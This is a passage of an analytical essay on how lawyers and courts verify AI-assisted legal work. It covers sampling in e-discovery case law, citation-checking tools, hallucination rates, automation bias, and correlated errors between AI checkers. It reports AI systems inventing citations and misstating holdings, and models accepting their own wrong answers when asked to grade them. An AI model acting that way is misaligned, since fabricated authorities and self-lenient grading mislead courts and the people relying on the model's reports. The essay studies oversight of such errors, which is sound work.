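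Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign each discovery response. The signature certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that the response is consistent with the rules, has no improper purpose, and is neither unreasonable nor unduly burdensome given the stakes of the case. It does not certify that the response is complete. The rule sets a higher standard for initial disclosures, which list the witnesses and documents a party may use to support its own side and must be "complete and correct".

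But the search method still has to be reasonable, and sampling became the way to show that it was. In *Victor Stanley, Inc. v. Creative Pipe, Inc.*, a Maryland case, the defendants used about 70 keywords to pick out privileged documents, then handed over 165 documents that they later said were privileged or protected. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, they did not tell the court what the keywords were or how they had chosen them, and identified no sampling or other test of the search. They had also dropped a request for a court-approved agreement that would have covered accidental disclosures. Magistrate Judge Paul Grimm (2008) held that they had lost any protection for all 165. He called sampling "the only prudent way to test the reliability of the keyword search", as quoted by another law firm, Seyfarth (2010). He meant sampling both the documents that the search had marked as privileged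 and those it had not.

Checking the second pile matters because searchers are bad judges of what they have missed. In a 1985 experiment, David Blair and M. E. Maron asked experienced lawyers and paralegals to search 40,000 documents about a rail accident in the San Francisco area and retrieve at least 75% of the relevant ones. The searchers thought they had succeeded, but on average they had found about 20% of the relevant documents.

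Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck (2012) describes that experiment in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe et al*, which appears to be the first court opinion to approve technology-assisted review, in which software learns from human decisions on a few thousand documents and then sorts the rest. Five women had sued the advertising group Publicis and its public relations subsidiary MSL for sex discrimination, and about three million emails had to be searched. MSL's software scored each email from zero to 100 by how likely it was to be relevant. MSL proposed to review and produce only the top 40,000, at an estimated cost of $200,000. Peck refused to set a cut-off before seeing what the software would leave out.

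He did accept MSL's plan to train the software in seven rounds, with lawyers reviewing at least 500 documents in each, but warned that he might order more rounds if the results had not settled by then. MSL would then draw a random sample of 2,399 from the emails the software had discarded and check it for anything highly relevant. It would show the plaintiffs every document it looked at along the way, except privileged ones.

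The plaintiffs objected that this protected MSL's lawyers if they certified an incomplete production. Peck replied that they had misread Rule 26(g), which requires completeness only of initial disclosures. He said that with three million emails, "no lawyer using any search method could honestly certify" that a production was complete. If the software had discarded 2.9 million emails and all 2,399 in the sample had been irrelevant, the discarded emails could still have included about 3,600 relevant ones by the rule of three. Rule 26(g) accepts such a result because the signer certifies only a reasonable effort in proportion to the case.

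Three years later, Peck (2015), in *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale, S.A. et al*, wrote that it was "black letter law" that courts would let a party use this kind of software. He also warned against holding it to a higher standard than keyword searches or human review, since parties would then avoid it for fear of spending the savings on court disputes. The agreed protocol in that case gives the formula for the sample size:

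n = X² × N × P × (1 − P) / (E² × (N − 1) + X² × P × (1 − P))

Here N is the number of documents, E is the margin of error, X is 1.96 for 95% confidence, and P is the expected share of relevant documents, set at 0.5 when that share is unknown. With a margin of two percentage points, the formula gives a sample of 2,395 for a million documents and 2,399 for three million.

### Why a low miss rate can mislead

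Peck's opinions rely on two measures. Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the review found, and precision is the share of the documents it selected that are relevant. Nobody knows the total number of relevant documents, so lawyers estimate recall, often by sampling the discarded pile. The elusion rate is the share of that pile that is relevant.

A document review can have a low elusion rate, meaning that only a small share of the discarded documents are relevant, and still miss nearly half of the relevant ones. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, gives an example in which 100,000 of a million documents are relevant. The software selects 100,000 documents, of which 55,000 are relevant, and discards the other 900,000. The 45,000 relevant documents it missed are 5% of the discarded pile, so the elusion rate is 5%, but recall is only 55%.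 Three of the five authors work for Relativity, which sells review software, so they have an interest in courts accepting such tools, but their arithmetic is easy to check.

The gap widens when relevant documents are rare. If only 2% of a collection is relevant, software that discards every document has an elusion rate of 2%, though it has found nothing. A limit on elusion is therefore close to meaningless without an estimate of how many relevant documents the collection contains. The *Rio Tinto* protocol dealt with this by requiring each side to disclose the recall estimated from its sample.

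The recall estimate is also imprecise when relevant documents are rare. Ahmadia and colleagues describe a collection of 500,000 documents, of which an earlier sample suggested 10,000 were relevant. The software selects 8,500. Reviewers then check 1,500 of the rest and find ten relevant ones, which implies that the software missed about 3,290 and that recall is 67%. With only ten relevant documents found, the 95% range for recall runs from 41% to 83%. The true uncertainty is greater, because this range doesn't account for sampling error in the 10,000 figure.

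### Generative AI as the reviewer

The older software learned from lawyers' decisions, and lawyers usually reviewed the documents it ranked highly. Generative AI can work from written instructions and make the final decision on each document, which leaves sampling as the main human check.

In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, subscribers accuse LinkedIn of monopolising its market. LinkedIn narrowed its files with 25 search strings and ran Relativity's AI tool on the remaining files. People then checked samples of each category the tool had produced. The subscribers asked for the elusion estimates, the error rate and the number of human reviewers, but Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused the request in June 2026. *When the AI Is the Reviewer* (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026) explains that she held LinkedIn had disclosed enough by describing its sampling, and that the subscribers had to identify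 a specific deficiency before they could investigate the process. They had complained only that the review covered 204,444 documents, and she thought that number alone proved nothing.

A week later, in another case in the same federal district, *James v. Cerebras Systems*, a judge approved a protocol in which the parties had agreed to share nearly everything that Beeler refused to order. According to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026), each side must disclose its instructions to the AI system, and any change to them within three business days. It must also check a random sample of the documents the AI excluded, with 95% confidence and a two-point margin of error, and the parties expect no more than 3% of the excluded documents to be relevant. By itself, that limit would let software pass even if it found no relevant documents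 in a collection where 2% are relevant.

ACEDS's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026), a commentary on the two cases, advises lawyers to negotiate for these figures at the start, because a court probably won't order them later. That is sensible after *Schulte*, but the ruling leaves requesters in a difficult position because they can't see what the AI discarded, and the elusion sample is the most direct evidence of a deficiency. Peck suggested in *Rio Tinto* that a requester could also look for gaps in the production, but this reveals a missing email only if someone knew to expect it.

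Beeler's ruling is easier to defend as a reading of the agreement the parties negotiated in 2023, which required only that a party disclose its use of such software. It is weaker as a general policy, because a party that has already drawn and checked a sample can hand over the elusion figure with very little effort. *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles*, a 2026 New York Law Journal column, credits the sampling and validation around the tool with making LinkedIn's review defensible. But Beeler relied on LinkedIn's description of its sampling and did not require the results.

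Other judges have let the opponent see part of a sample. Two days after *Schulte*, a judge in the same district ordered Uber to give the Federal Trade Commission a random sample of the training documents that its reviewers had marked as not responsive. HaystackID's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases* reports that in a separate case in 2025, the court let Uber review samples of the plaintiffs' social media posts and dispute their lawyers' decisions about which to produce. An opponent has more reason to look hard at a sample than the side that drew it, which would rather find nothing.

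### Why the method transfers badly to a single brief

Williams identifies three features of document review that make sampling work: the software sorts a fixed set of documents, people can establish the right answer for a sample at reasonable cost, and the legal standard is itself a rate. He argues that a generated brief has none of these features, because reviewing it can take as much work as writing it, it is a one-off that does not represent a larger group, and inventing a case is a different kind of failure from missing 5% of relevant emails.

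He goes slightly too far in concluding that statistical methods do not apply. The 40 citations in a brief are also a fixed set, and a lawyer can check in two minutes whether any one of them exists. Statistical methods work on them, but the *Rio Tinto* formula, with the same margin of two points, gives a sample size of 40, so she would have to check every citation. His third point is the strongest, as the borrower's lawyer in *LeTennier* found after telling the judges that 90% of the citations were accurate.

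Sampling is more useful for measuring a tool than for clearing a document. At the costs assumed earlier, a two-minute lookup stops being worthwhile when fewer than about one citation in 475 is false. To show with 95% confidence that a tool's error rate is below that, a firm would need about 1,500 random lookups that turn up no fakes, allowing for the few that a lookup misses. That is every citation in fifty briefs, which a large firm could check and a group of firms could check easily. The American Bar Association's ethics opinion on generative AI leaves room for this, saying that a lawyer may do less checking when earlier tests of a tool give a "reasonable basis for relying on its results".

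Williams doubts that lawyers can produce such evidence for themselves. A result for short summaries in one state's law does not carry over to long arguments in another's, and developers change their models, sometimes without changing the version name. Firms also keep their tests private, so they can't build on each other's results. These are good reasons to pool results and repeat tests, and a court would be right to give little weight to an old pilot on a handful of documents. In any case, a measured error rate would not satisfy a court that wants a human to read every citation, as the Second Circuit did in *Park*.

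### Errors that are not in the output

The errors discussed so far are errors of commission, which a reader can find by comparing the right item with its source. A reader can't find an error of omission, such as a binding decision that the brief leaves out, by reviewing the output alone. The brief reads the same whether or not the state's highest court rejected its main argument last month, so the lawyer has to look outside the brief to find out.

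In document discovery, any relevant emails that the review missed are in the discarded pile, so a checker knows where to look. For a legal brief, the corresponding pile is all the law it doesn't cite, and a random sample of that would almost certainly miss an omitted precedent. If one missing precedent is among a million decisions, a sample of 300 has about a one-in-3,300 chance of including it.

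A targeted search does much better. Williams quotes a New York judge who sees "jurisdictional slippage", such as ignoring a decision that binds the court, as a major problem in AI-written filings. That suggests searching the binding court's recent decisions on each main point, which may take minutes instead of the hours a full search takes.

Comparing two searches gives a rough estimate of what is missing. Suppose the lawyer spends half an hour looking for authority before reading the AI draft, and finds ten decisions that a good brief should address. If eight of them are in the draft, the draft probably covers about 80% of what it should. This assumes that the two searches miss cases independently, but both are likely to overlook the obscure ones, so 80% is probably too high. Still, the lawyer has found two missing decisions that rereading the draft would not have revealed.

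### Checking the riskiest items first

Random sampling wastes effort when the signer knows that some items are more likely to be wrong or would do more harm if they were. Suppose a lawyer has 1,000 AI-drafted complaints. A hundred of them rest on client records more than five years old, and a fifth of those are wrong. Of the other 900, 1% are wrong, so the batch contains 29 bad complaints. If she has time for 100 checks, she will find about three of them with a random sample and 20 by checking all the complaints that rest on old records.

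The date of Wilner's last contact with each client would have been a natural way to sort the tobacco suits. In a brief, applying the cost formula item by item in the same way would mean checking the cases the argument depends on, where an error does the most harm, and narrow points with few decisions, where an AI system is most likely to invent something.

Risk-weighted checks don't measure the error rate of the whole batch. A lawyer who took the 20% error rate among the old records as typical would expect 200 bad complaints instead of 29. She can correct for this by sampling each group separately and weighting the results by size. A tenth of the batch at 20% and nine-tenths at 1% gives 2.9%. Ahmadia and colleagues call this stratified sampling. They think simple random sampling is enough for most reviews and would keep the more complicated design for cases where the groups are likely to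 differ.

Her ideas about risk may also be wrong. The made-up quotation in the Kansas patent brief was attributed to *i4i v. Microsoft*, a famous decision that a lawyer checking the riskiest citations first might well have left until last. So some checks should always go to items that look safe. MSL's lawyers in *Da Silva Moore* used their judgement to choose many of the training documents, but the final test of the discarded pile used a random sample.

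### Sampling as a trigger for full review

A signer can also use a sample to decide whether to check everything. Peck wrote that a single "hot" (highly relevant) document in the final sample might require MSL to retrain the software or search some other way, while several documents that added nothing to the case might not matter. In *Rio Tinto*, one side's process required it to repeat the training whenever reviewers overturned more of the sampled decisions than the margin of error allowed. The magistrate in *Business Guides* treated the first bad listings as a reason to check the rest. In *Lacey*, K&L Gates did not treat the two citations that the special master had questioned as such a reason, and removed only those two.

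Checking a random sample, and then the rest only if the sample contains an error, works well when errors are common but poorly when they are rare. About nine of the 27 citations in the *Lacey* brief were wrong, so fully checking five at random would have exposed at least one of them about 89% of the time. In the brief with two fakes among 40 citations, a lawyer who starts with ten at random will catch the problem only 44% of the time. She will look up 23 citations on average, which is more than half the work of checking them all.

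A spot check also works only if there is time to act on the result. Had Wilner sampled his list at the start of 2007, he would have had a year to fix it before the deadline. If he had taken the same sample in the first week of January 2008, he could only have filed fewer suits or told the court what he had not checked. The lawyer with the midnight deadline should likewise read a few cases at nine, while she can still cut sections or ask for an extension.

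The signer should decide in advance what result will trigger a full review. Otherwise the signer may be tempted to explain a bad item away, correct it and draw another sample. If 1% of a batch is wrong, a random sample of 100 comes up clean 37% of the time, but someone willing to draw up to three samples will get a clean one about 75% of the time. The plaintiffs in *Da Silva Moore* complained that nobody had said how many relevant emails in the final sample would be too many. Peck thought it too early to choose a number, because the right one depended on what the review found and what it cost. Cost was a reasonable concern, but a party that sets its own limit after seeing the sample can nearly always find a reason to accept the result. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend writing the plan down before the review starts and having people check the sample without knowing how the software classified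 each document.

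## Automated checkers and the limits of human review

Sampling reduces the number of checks, but each check still takes as much work as before. Making each check easier would also narrow the gap between the effort of producing output and the effort of verifying it, and some kinds of output have already become easier to check.

### Which outputs are cheap to check

People often expect checking an answer to take less work than finding it, and for some tasks it does. Solving an equation may take a page of work, but anyone can test a proposed solution by substituting it back in. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verification Mirage* that many tasks lack this advantage. Checking someone's reading of a medical image, for example, may mean reading the image again. Legal work includes tasks of both kinds.

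| Output | How to check it | Cost of running the check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof written for a proof-checking program | Run the program | Almost nothing | Whether the theorem is the one people wanted |
| Code with good tests | Run the tests | Almost nothing | Cases that no test covers |
| Citation | Look it up in a case database | Two minutes by hand, less by software | Whether the case supports the point |
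| Legal argument | Read the authorities and search for contrary ones | Hours | Points on which careful lawyers disagree |
| Disputed fact | Find documents and question witnesses | Days or more | What happened, if the evidence conflicts |

A proof checker such as Lean checks proofs written in a formal language, where every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small core program tests each step, so it doesn't matter whether a mathematician or an AI system wrote the proof. Writing a proof in this form can take a great deal of work, but rechecking it by computer takes almost none.

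A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person still has to confirm that the statement means what mathematicians intended. Suppose a programmer wants to prove that a sorting program always puts a list in order, but by mistake writes a statement that covers only lists with one item. The checker will accept a trivial proof that shows nothing about longer lists. For a serious theorem, an expert has to read the formal definitions and confirm that each one matches what mathematicians mean by the term. This takes skill, but it is usually far less work than reading a long proof.

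Tests for computer code are also nearly free to run, but they cover only the cases someone thought of. Suppose a law firm's program calculates when a 21-day deadline expires, and all its tests use deadlines that fall on weekdays. The program could pass every test and still be wrong about a Sunday deadline, which the federal rules move to the next working day. If one AI system wrote both the program and the tests, it may have left weekends out of both.

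No program can do the same for a legal argument. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a claim is reliable only if the authority it cites is real and supports it in the right jurisdiction, at the right date and at the right stage of a case. A brief might cite the 2015 ruling against the Hanna firm as a finding that its lawyers spent a minute on each lawsuit. The case is real and the opinion discusses that allegation, but the judge was only assuming it to be true. A lawyer has to read the opinion to notice this.

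Ma doubts that better AI alone will let checking keep up with production, because careless people can always use worse systems, and because one improvement in generation yields many more outputs, each of which somebody must check separately. The second reason is weaker for proofs, code and citation lookups, where a computer can run thousands of checks at once, than for arguments and facts. Ma's "blueprints" borrow from a Lean tool that breaks a long theorem into short claims for people to work on separately, but Ma accepts that outside mathematics they can at most make inspection easier.

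### How citation checkers work

Citation-checking software extracts each citation from a draft and looks it up in a database of court decisions. It can then search the decision for any quoted words. Deciding whether the case supports the point takes judgement, so recent checkers use a language model for that.

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested how well this works. They took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before AI drafting was common, and planted errors in half of them. They added 300 statements of what a case held, most of them false, which language models had written for an earlier study. Each AI system acted as an agent, choosing its own searches of the web and CourtListener, the free database run by Free Law Project. It had up to 30 steps for each excerpt and kept a running list of the citations, quotations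 and holdings it had confirmed, rejected or not yet settled.

With these tools, OpenAI's GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors. Without them it found 58.2%, so access to the sources made a large difference.

| Level of check | What simple software can do | What GPT-5 with search tools did |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Match the name, volume and page, if the database has the case | Found more than 80% of invented cases and mismatched names |
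| Is the quotation exact? | Search the opinion for the words | Found 95.2% of altered quotations |
| Does the source support the point? | Nothing useful | Found 83.2% of misstated holdings |

The result for holdings probably overstates the checker's ability. Only 42 of the 300 AI-written statements were correct, so a checker that flagged nearly all of them as wrong would have scored well.

GPT-5 also raised many false alarms. Only 40.8% of the passages it flagged were wrong, or about 1.2 false alarms for each error in the test. About a quarter of the citations in the whole collection contained errors, so GPT-5 raised roughly 0.4 false alarms for each sound citation. At that rate, a brief with thirty sound citations would produce about 12 false alarms. Clearing them at two minutes each would take 24 minutes, while looking up all thirty citations by hand would take an hour. Claude Opus 4.8,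 running in Anthropic's agent software Claude Code, would have raised about two false alarms on the same brief, but it found only 62.8% of the errors in the test. Developers have since released stronger models, so both results are probably out of date.

A better model cannot make up for a missing source. The test included 132 valid citations that returned no result in CourtListener. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper Google model, flagged 65.9% of them as false, and GPT-5 flagged 25%. A failed search is strong evidence of a fake when the citation is to a standard printed series, as with *Varghese*, but much weaker evidence when it is to an obscure decision that has only a commercial database's reference number.

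GPT-5 found only 52.8% of wrong page references, largely because many free copies of opinions lack the official page numbers. Canadian lawyers fund CanLII, a free public database with generally complete coverage of decisions since 2001, and a Canadian tribunal has described checking a case there as "a simple search". American citations are therefore harder to check partly because of who controls access to the case law, and legislators and courts could change that.

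The agent also found more than ten mistakes that people had made in the original briefs. That is a good reason to run a checker before filing, and *Bock* gives no reason to object to automated preparation. But a lawyer in the Tenth Circuit must still certify that a human verified every authority, so the software can speed up her work there but not replace it.

### Error rates measured since 2024

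The well-known finding that commercial legal research tools erred on 17 to 33% of questions dates from 2024. Researchers have since tested other systems, mostly ones they built themselves or free public ones.

Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting requests to eight versions of ChatGPT's standard free model, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of GPT-3.5's citations were false. The rate was 1.23% for the best version, from mid-2024, but 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. If errors fall independently, 31% of briefs with thirty citations would contain at least one false citation at a 1.23% rate, and 87% would at 6.57%. Newer models also cited more cases per document and chose less famous cases, which take longer to check.

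Liu and colleagues conclude that the problem will not correct itself as models improve. The number of known court cases has kept growing. According to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), 1,264 of the 2,203 cases on one public tracker date from 2026, although Charlotin's quarterly figures have fallen since the start of that year. But the newest model Liu and colleagues tested was a year old by late 2026, and they tested raw drafts, some of which a lawyer would have corrected before filing.

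Tools that retrieve documents before answering do better, though the results depend heavily on the retrieval. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight research systems on 317 questions about European data protection law and a French-language civil code. They counted an answer as bad if it contained any claim that the reference material contradicted or did not support.

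The best system, GPT-5 with a keyword search, gave bad answers to 20.1% of the data protection questions and 8.3% of the civil code questions. With a search that matched meaning instead of keywords, the same model's rates rose to 36.2% and 22%. The worst system, built on a small open model, gave bad answers to 48.3% of the data protection questions. Most bad answers contained only one bad claim. The best system's data protection answers averaged about 18 claims, and although only 1.5% of those claims were bad, that was enough to make one answer in five bad.

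*Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) found that 66.9% of the models' references to precedents were false, compared with 14.8% of their references to statutes. This difference supports checking case citations first when time is short. Giving the models the text of the relevant law reduced the errors.

Recent evidence on the commercial products most lawyers use is mainly anecdotal. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that the Westlaw and Lexis AI tools often cited real cases for things those cases do not say, and gave an example about temporary insanity in Missouri. *Commit or Abstain?* describes a federal case from October 2026 in which the person who wrote several filings admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. Neither shows how often this happens. Williams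 adds that the existing studies use methods too different to compare, so lawyers can't look up a current error rate for the tools they use.

### How often people catch AI errors

The rule for checking also depends on the catch rate. Williams notes that the studies of legal tools don't measure how easy the errors are to detect, so the best evidence comes from experiments on other tasks.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, and also when they had a favourable view of AI. Correcting a wrong sentence in a legal brief also takes more work than accepting it, because the reviewer has to find the right case.

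People also open few of the sources they are given. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared ways of showing users how uncertain a language model was. When the display marked uncertainty about individual relations within an answer, participants clicked source links for 11.8% of right answers and 20.4% of wrong ones. In the baseline version, the two rates did not differ significantly. The display helped participants choose what to check, but they still clicked no source for about four in five wrong answers.

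A good track record probably makes people less watchful. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 577 people generated diagrams with an AI system that was made to fail 10%, 30% or 50% of the time, on either easy or hard diagrams. People who saw more errors used the system less. It is sensible to use a more reliable tool more, but a lawyer whose tool has produced twenty clean briefs may read the twenty-first less closely, even if it covers an unfamiliar area of law. The experiment measured how much people used the system, not how carefully they checked its output, so it is only indirect evidence that they become less watchful.

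Studies conflict on whether time pressure makes people rely more on automation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites a 2008 study in which it did and a 2022 study in which people relied on automation less, and suggests that the effect depends on the task. The lawyer with the midnight deadline has a simpler problem, because she has time to read only 18 of her 30 cases, however carefully she reads each one.

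*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that showed automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task. Evidence of the bias was much weaker when experts did something close to their real work. Lawyers who are responsible for a brief should therefore be better at checking AI output than online workers, though several expert reviewers missed each of the fake citations found in papers submitted to an AI conference.

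In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the US Military Academy and the general public made an identification and then received AI advice. They switched to a wrong recommendation in 9% of cases in one sample and 3.9% in the other. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. People who decide first may be harder to mislead, which would support looking for authority before reading the AI draft, but the experiment did not compare deciding before seeing the advice with deciding after.

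Rejecting correct advice matters because it means that review can add errors. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) allows for this in a rule about when a person should review what software has read from a document. Let q be the probability that the software is right, L the loss from an error, c the cost of the review, and r the probability that the item is still wrong afterwards. Accepting the item costs (1 − q) × L on average, and reviewing it costs c + r × L. Review therefore pays only when

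q < 1 − r − c/L

Suppose a review costs $10 and an error costs $5,000. If reviewers leave 0.5% of items wrong, review saves money when the software is wrong more than 0.7% of the time. If tired reviewers leave 2% wrong, the threshold rises to 2.2%. Reviewing output from software with a 1% error rate would then increase losses, even if the review were free. A lawyer can make a brief worse by rewriting a sound argument, but this is mostly not a problem with citation lookups, because missing a fake citation leaves the brief no worse than it was.

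Explanations from the AI system are a poor way to help reviewers catch errors. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several studies in which explanations made people agree with an AI system whether or not it was right. A written policy may not help much either. According to Williams, the firm in *Withers* required its lawyers to verify AI output independently, but one of them still filed invented material.

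### When one AI system checks another

A second AI model may be a cheap way to catch errors that people miss. How much it helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first model.

Suppose a draft contains 100 errors and each of two AI checkers catches 80. If their misses are unrelated, the second checker catches 80% of the 20 errors that the first one missed, and four get through. Now suppose that both checkers always miss the same 15 errors. To catch 80 overall, each must catch 80 of the other 85, missing about 6% of them. If those remaining misses are unrelated, 15 + 85 × (5/85)², or about 15.3, errors get past both checkers. The second checker then catches fewer than five of the 20 errors that the first one missed, or about 24%. The rule for checking should use this lower rate for d.

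Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this overlap. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. A standard formula converts k judges, whose errors have an average correlation φ, into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

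Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while the expected number for independent judges was less than one. People disagree on many of these questions, so the judges' errors may overlap less on plain factual checks.

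Better models may not remove the overlap in errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are more strongly correlated when the models are individually accurate or come from the same developer. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different type of AI judge.

The overlap is worst when a model checks its own work. Jin and colleagues had six models answer questions about medical images and then judge the answers in a fresh session. On average, the models accepted 71% of the wrong answers. Each model's odds of accepting an error were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the error was its own as when it was another model's. When a model answered again without seeing its original wrong answer, it gave the same or a compatible answer 79% of the time. These were fairly small models, so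 the figures may not apply to the strongest systems.

Jin and colleagues got better results by replacing the question of whether an answer was right with a specific test. The model identified a visible feature that would distinguish the answer from a rival, then looked for that feature without seeing either answer. An early version caught 23.9% of the wrong answers the model had accepted, but it also rejected 12.1% of the right ones. A lawyer could adapt the idea by asking an AI checker which sentence of an opinion states the claimed holding, then reading that sentence herself.

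Having a different model do the second review can catch more errors. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's model found 56.7%. But two reviews by the other company's stronger model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from that model's ability rather than from combining different models. Song also could not verify some of the records for the same-model reviews.

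An AI checker may share the drafting model's habits, but comparing a citation with the text of the decision can reveal the resulting errors. A checker that relies only on what it learned in training has no outside source to check against. That is probably why search tools raised GPT-5's catch rate so much in the test by Liu and colleagues.

### Checking only selected steps

Checks that cost little individually can still be expensive in total. Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) studied this in *SWE-VERIFIER* with an AI agent that repairs software in steps, such as reading a file or editing code. At a checked step, the agent proposes several actions and a verifier chooses one. Without a verifier, the agent solved 75.5% of 500 repair tasks.

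| What the verifier checked | Tasks solved | Total cost, relative to no checking |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| Every step, using the agent's own model | 75.3% | 3.35 |
| Every step, using a small model | 76.4% | 2.26 |
| The 3.4% of steps that a trained small model scored as weak | 77.2% | 1.09 |
| Every fifth step | 75.0% | 1.39 |

Checking only the weak steps cost less than half as much as checking every step and solved slightly more tasks. Checking every fifth step cost 39% more than no checking and solved slightly fewer tasks, though the difference in tasks solved is small enough to be chance. With a fixed schedule, most checks fall on steps that were already fine.

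Even the best option cost more than leaving the agent alone. Over 100 tasks, it solved about 1.7 more at an extra cost equal to nine ordinary attempts, or roughly five attempts per additional solution. That is worthwhile only if a solution is worth much more than an attempt costs. These figures also leave out the cost of running the small verifier.

Checking only part of the output works only if the right items are selected. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026) describes a system for labelling online shopping data that sent 21.7% of its test items to people because they looked ambiguous. Two AI models had labelled only 39.7% and 33.8% of those items correctly, compared with at least 75% of the others, so the selection was good. But both models were wrong on about one in eight of the items the system did not send.

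A model's stated confidence is a weaker guide. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) set a target of 85% accuracy, on a typical task, for labels that a model gave with at least 90% confidence. The labels reached only 82.4%, even without the task that lowered the result most. The shortfall could be due to chance, but even 85% would be far too low for a court filing. If one in six confident citations were false, a brief with thirty of them would contain about five false citations.

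## Rival answers on how the duty should scale with output

A signer who checks only the riskiest items still signs for all of them, and the phrase "reasonable under the circumstances" doesn't settle when that is acceptable. It leaves open whether a large output lowers the duty to check each item, raises it or has no effect. Judges, bar associations and scholars have given answers that fall into four groups:

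- a floor, under which the signer makes the same minimum check of every item, whatever the volume;
- proportion, under which the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task;
- a cap, under which nobody signs more than they can properly check;
- liability, under which signers check as much or as little as they like and pay for the harm their errors cause.

Few people hold any of these in a pure form, and some combine two of them.

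### The same minimum for every item

Rodriguez proposes that the Advisory Committee set a minimum standard of checking for anyone who uses generative AI in a court paper. The signer would have to take reasonable steps to confirm that every authority exists and supports the point it is cited for, and would have to review any AI-written argument for logic, clarity and merit. Delegating these checks to a colleague or to software would not satisfy the duty. The minimum would appear in the committee's guidance. Rodriguez's draft amendments change only Rule 11's provisions on sanctions, not its four certifications.

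Judges had already set their own minimum requirements for checking. Judge Brantley Starr of the Northern District of Texas issued the earliest order on 30 May 2023, three days after The New York Times reported on *Mata*. He required everyone appearing before him to certify either that no generative AI would draft any part of a filing, or that a person would check the AI's language against printed reports or a traditional legal database. A week later Judge Michael Baylson in Pennsylvania ordered anyone who had used AI of any sort to disclose it and certify that they had verified every citation. According to the Southern District of New York's *Use of Generative AI*, a short practice rule, signers already certify under Rule 11 that "they have verified all cited sources for accuracy". Rule 11 doesn't mention cited sources, so the practice rule turns one application of a flexible standard into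 a fixed duty.

The argument for a floor runs as follows:

1. A reader relies on items one at a time, so the accuracy of the rest of the batch is no help to someone misled by the bad one.
2. The minimum check costs little enough to make on every item.
3. Signers and judges can apply a fixed list more easily than a standard of reasonableness.
4. So the signer should make the minimum check on every item, however many there are.

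The first premise is sound for court papers. The second is true of looking up a case but doubtful for reading it. At two minutes for a lookup and ten for reading, Rodriguez's first two checks take eight hours for a brief with 40 citations. A lawyer who used to spend three days on such a brief still saves a lot of time, but much less than the speed of drafting would lead one to expect. Williams cites research that calls this the "verification-value paradox", because the time that AI saves goes largely into checking its output. The third premise holds for whether a case exists, but whether someone has reviewed an argument enough for "merit" is again a question of reasonableness.

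The main objection to a floor is that it requires more work with every added item, whether or not the check is likely to find anything. Judge Starr's order partly addressed this by letting a party who believed a platform was accurate enough for legal briefs ask him for permission to rely on it and explain why. The floor remained the default, and the burden of proof was on whoever wanted to check less.

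A minimum duty can also become the most that signers do. A lawyer who has to certify forty citations may spend the whole evening on them and never search for the decision that the draft left out. In *Malkeet LNU v. Blanche* (2026), quoted in the Daily Journal, the Ninth Circuit warned that after the notorious fabrications, "inaccuracies may prove more dangerous to our profession in the long run". A duty to check only that citations exist would miss these inaccuracies.

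Several minimum checking requirements apply only to papers that AI helped to write, which is hard to justify. *Comments on California's Proposed AI Rule*, by the legal software company Midpage, discusses a draft comment that would make verifying every cited authority part of a lawyer's duty of candour to the court, with a special mention of AI. Midpage objects that the special mention may suggest a lesser duty for other citations. Lawyers made citation errors before AI, and an error misleads a judge just as much when a person made it.

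### Orders to disclose the use of AI

The New York State Unified Court System's *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025) found that courts rarely ban AI from court papers outright. Some require signers to disclose its use, some also require them to certify that they verified the output, and others only warn of the risks.

A disclosure rule shows the judge which papers deserve a closer look, but it doesn't by itself change how much the signer must check. Raymond Brescia, a law professor whose work Rodriguez discusses, thinks such rules are a useful complement to sanctions because the rules apply before the harm happens.

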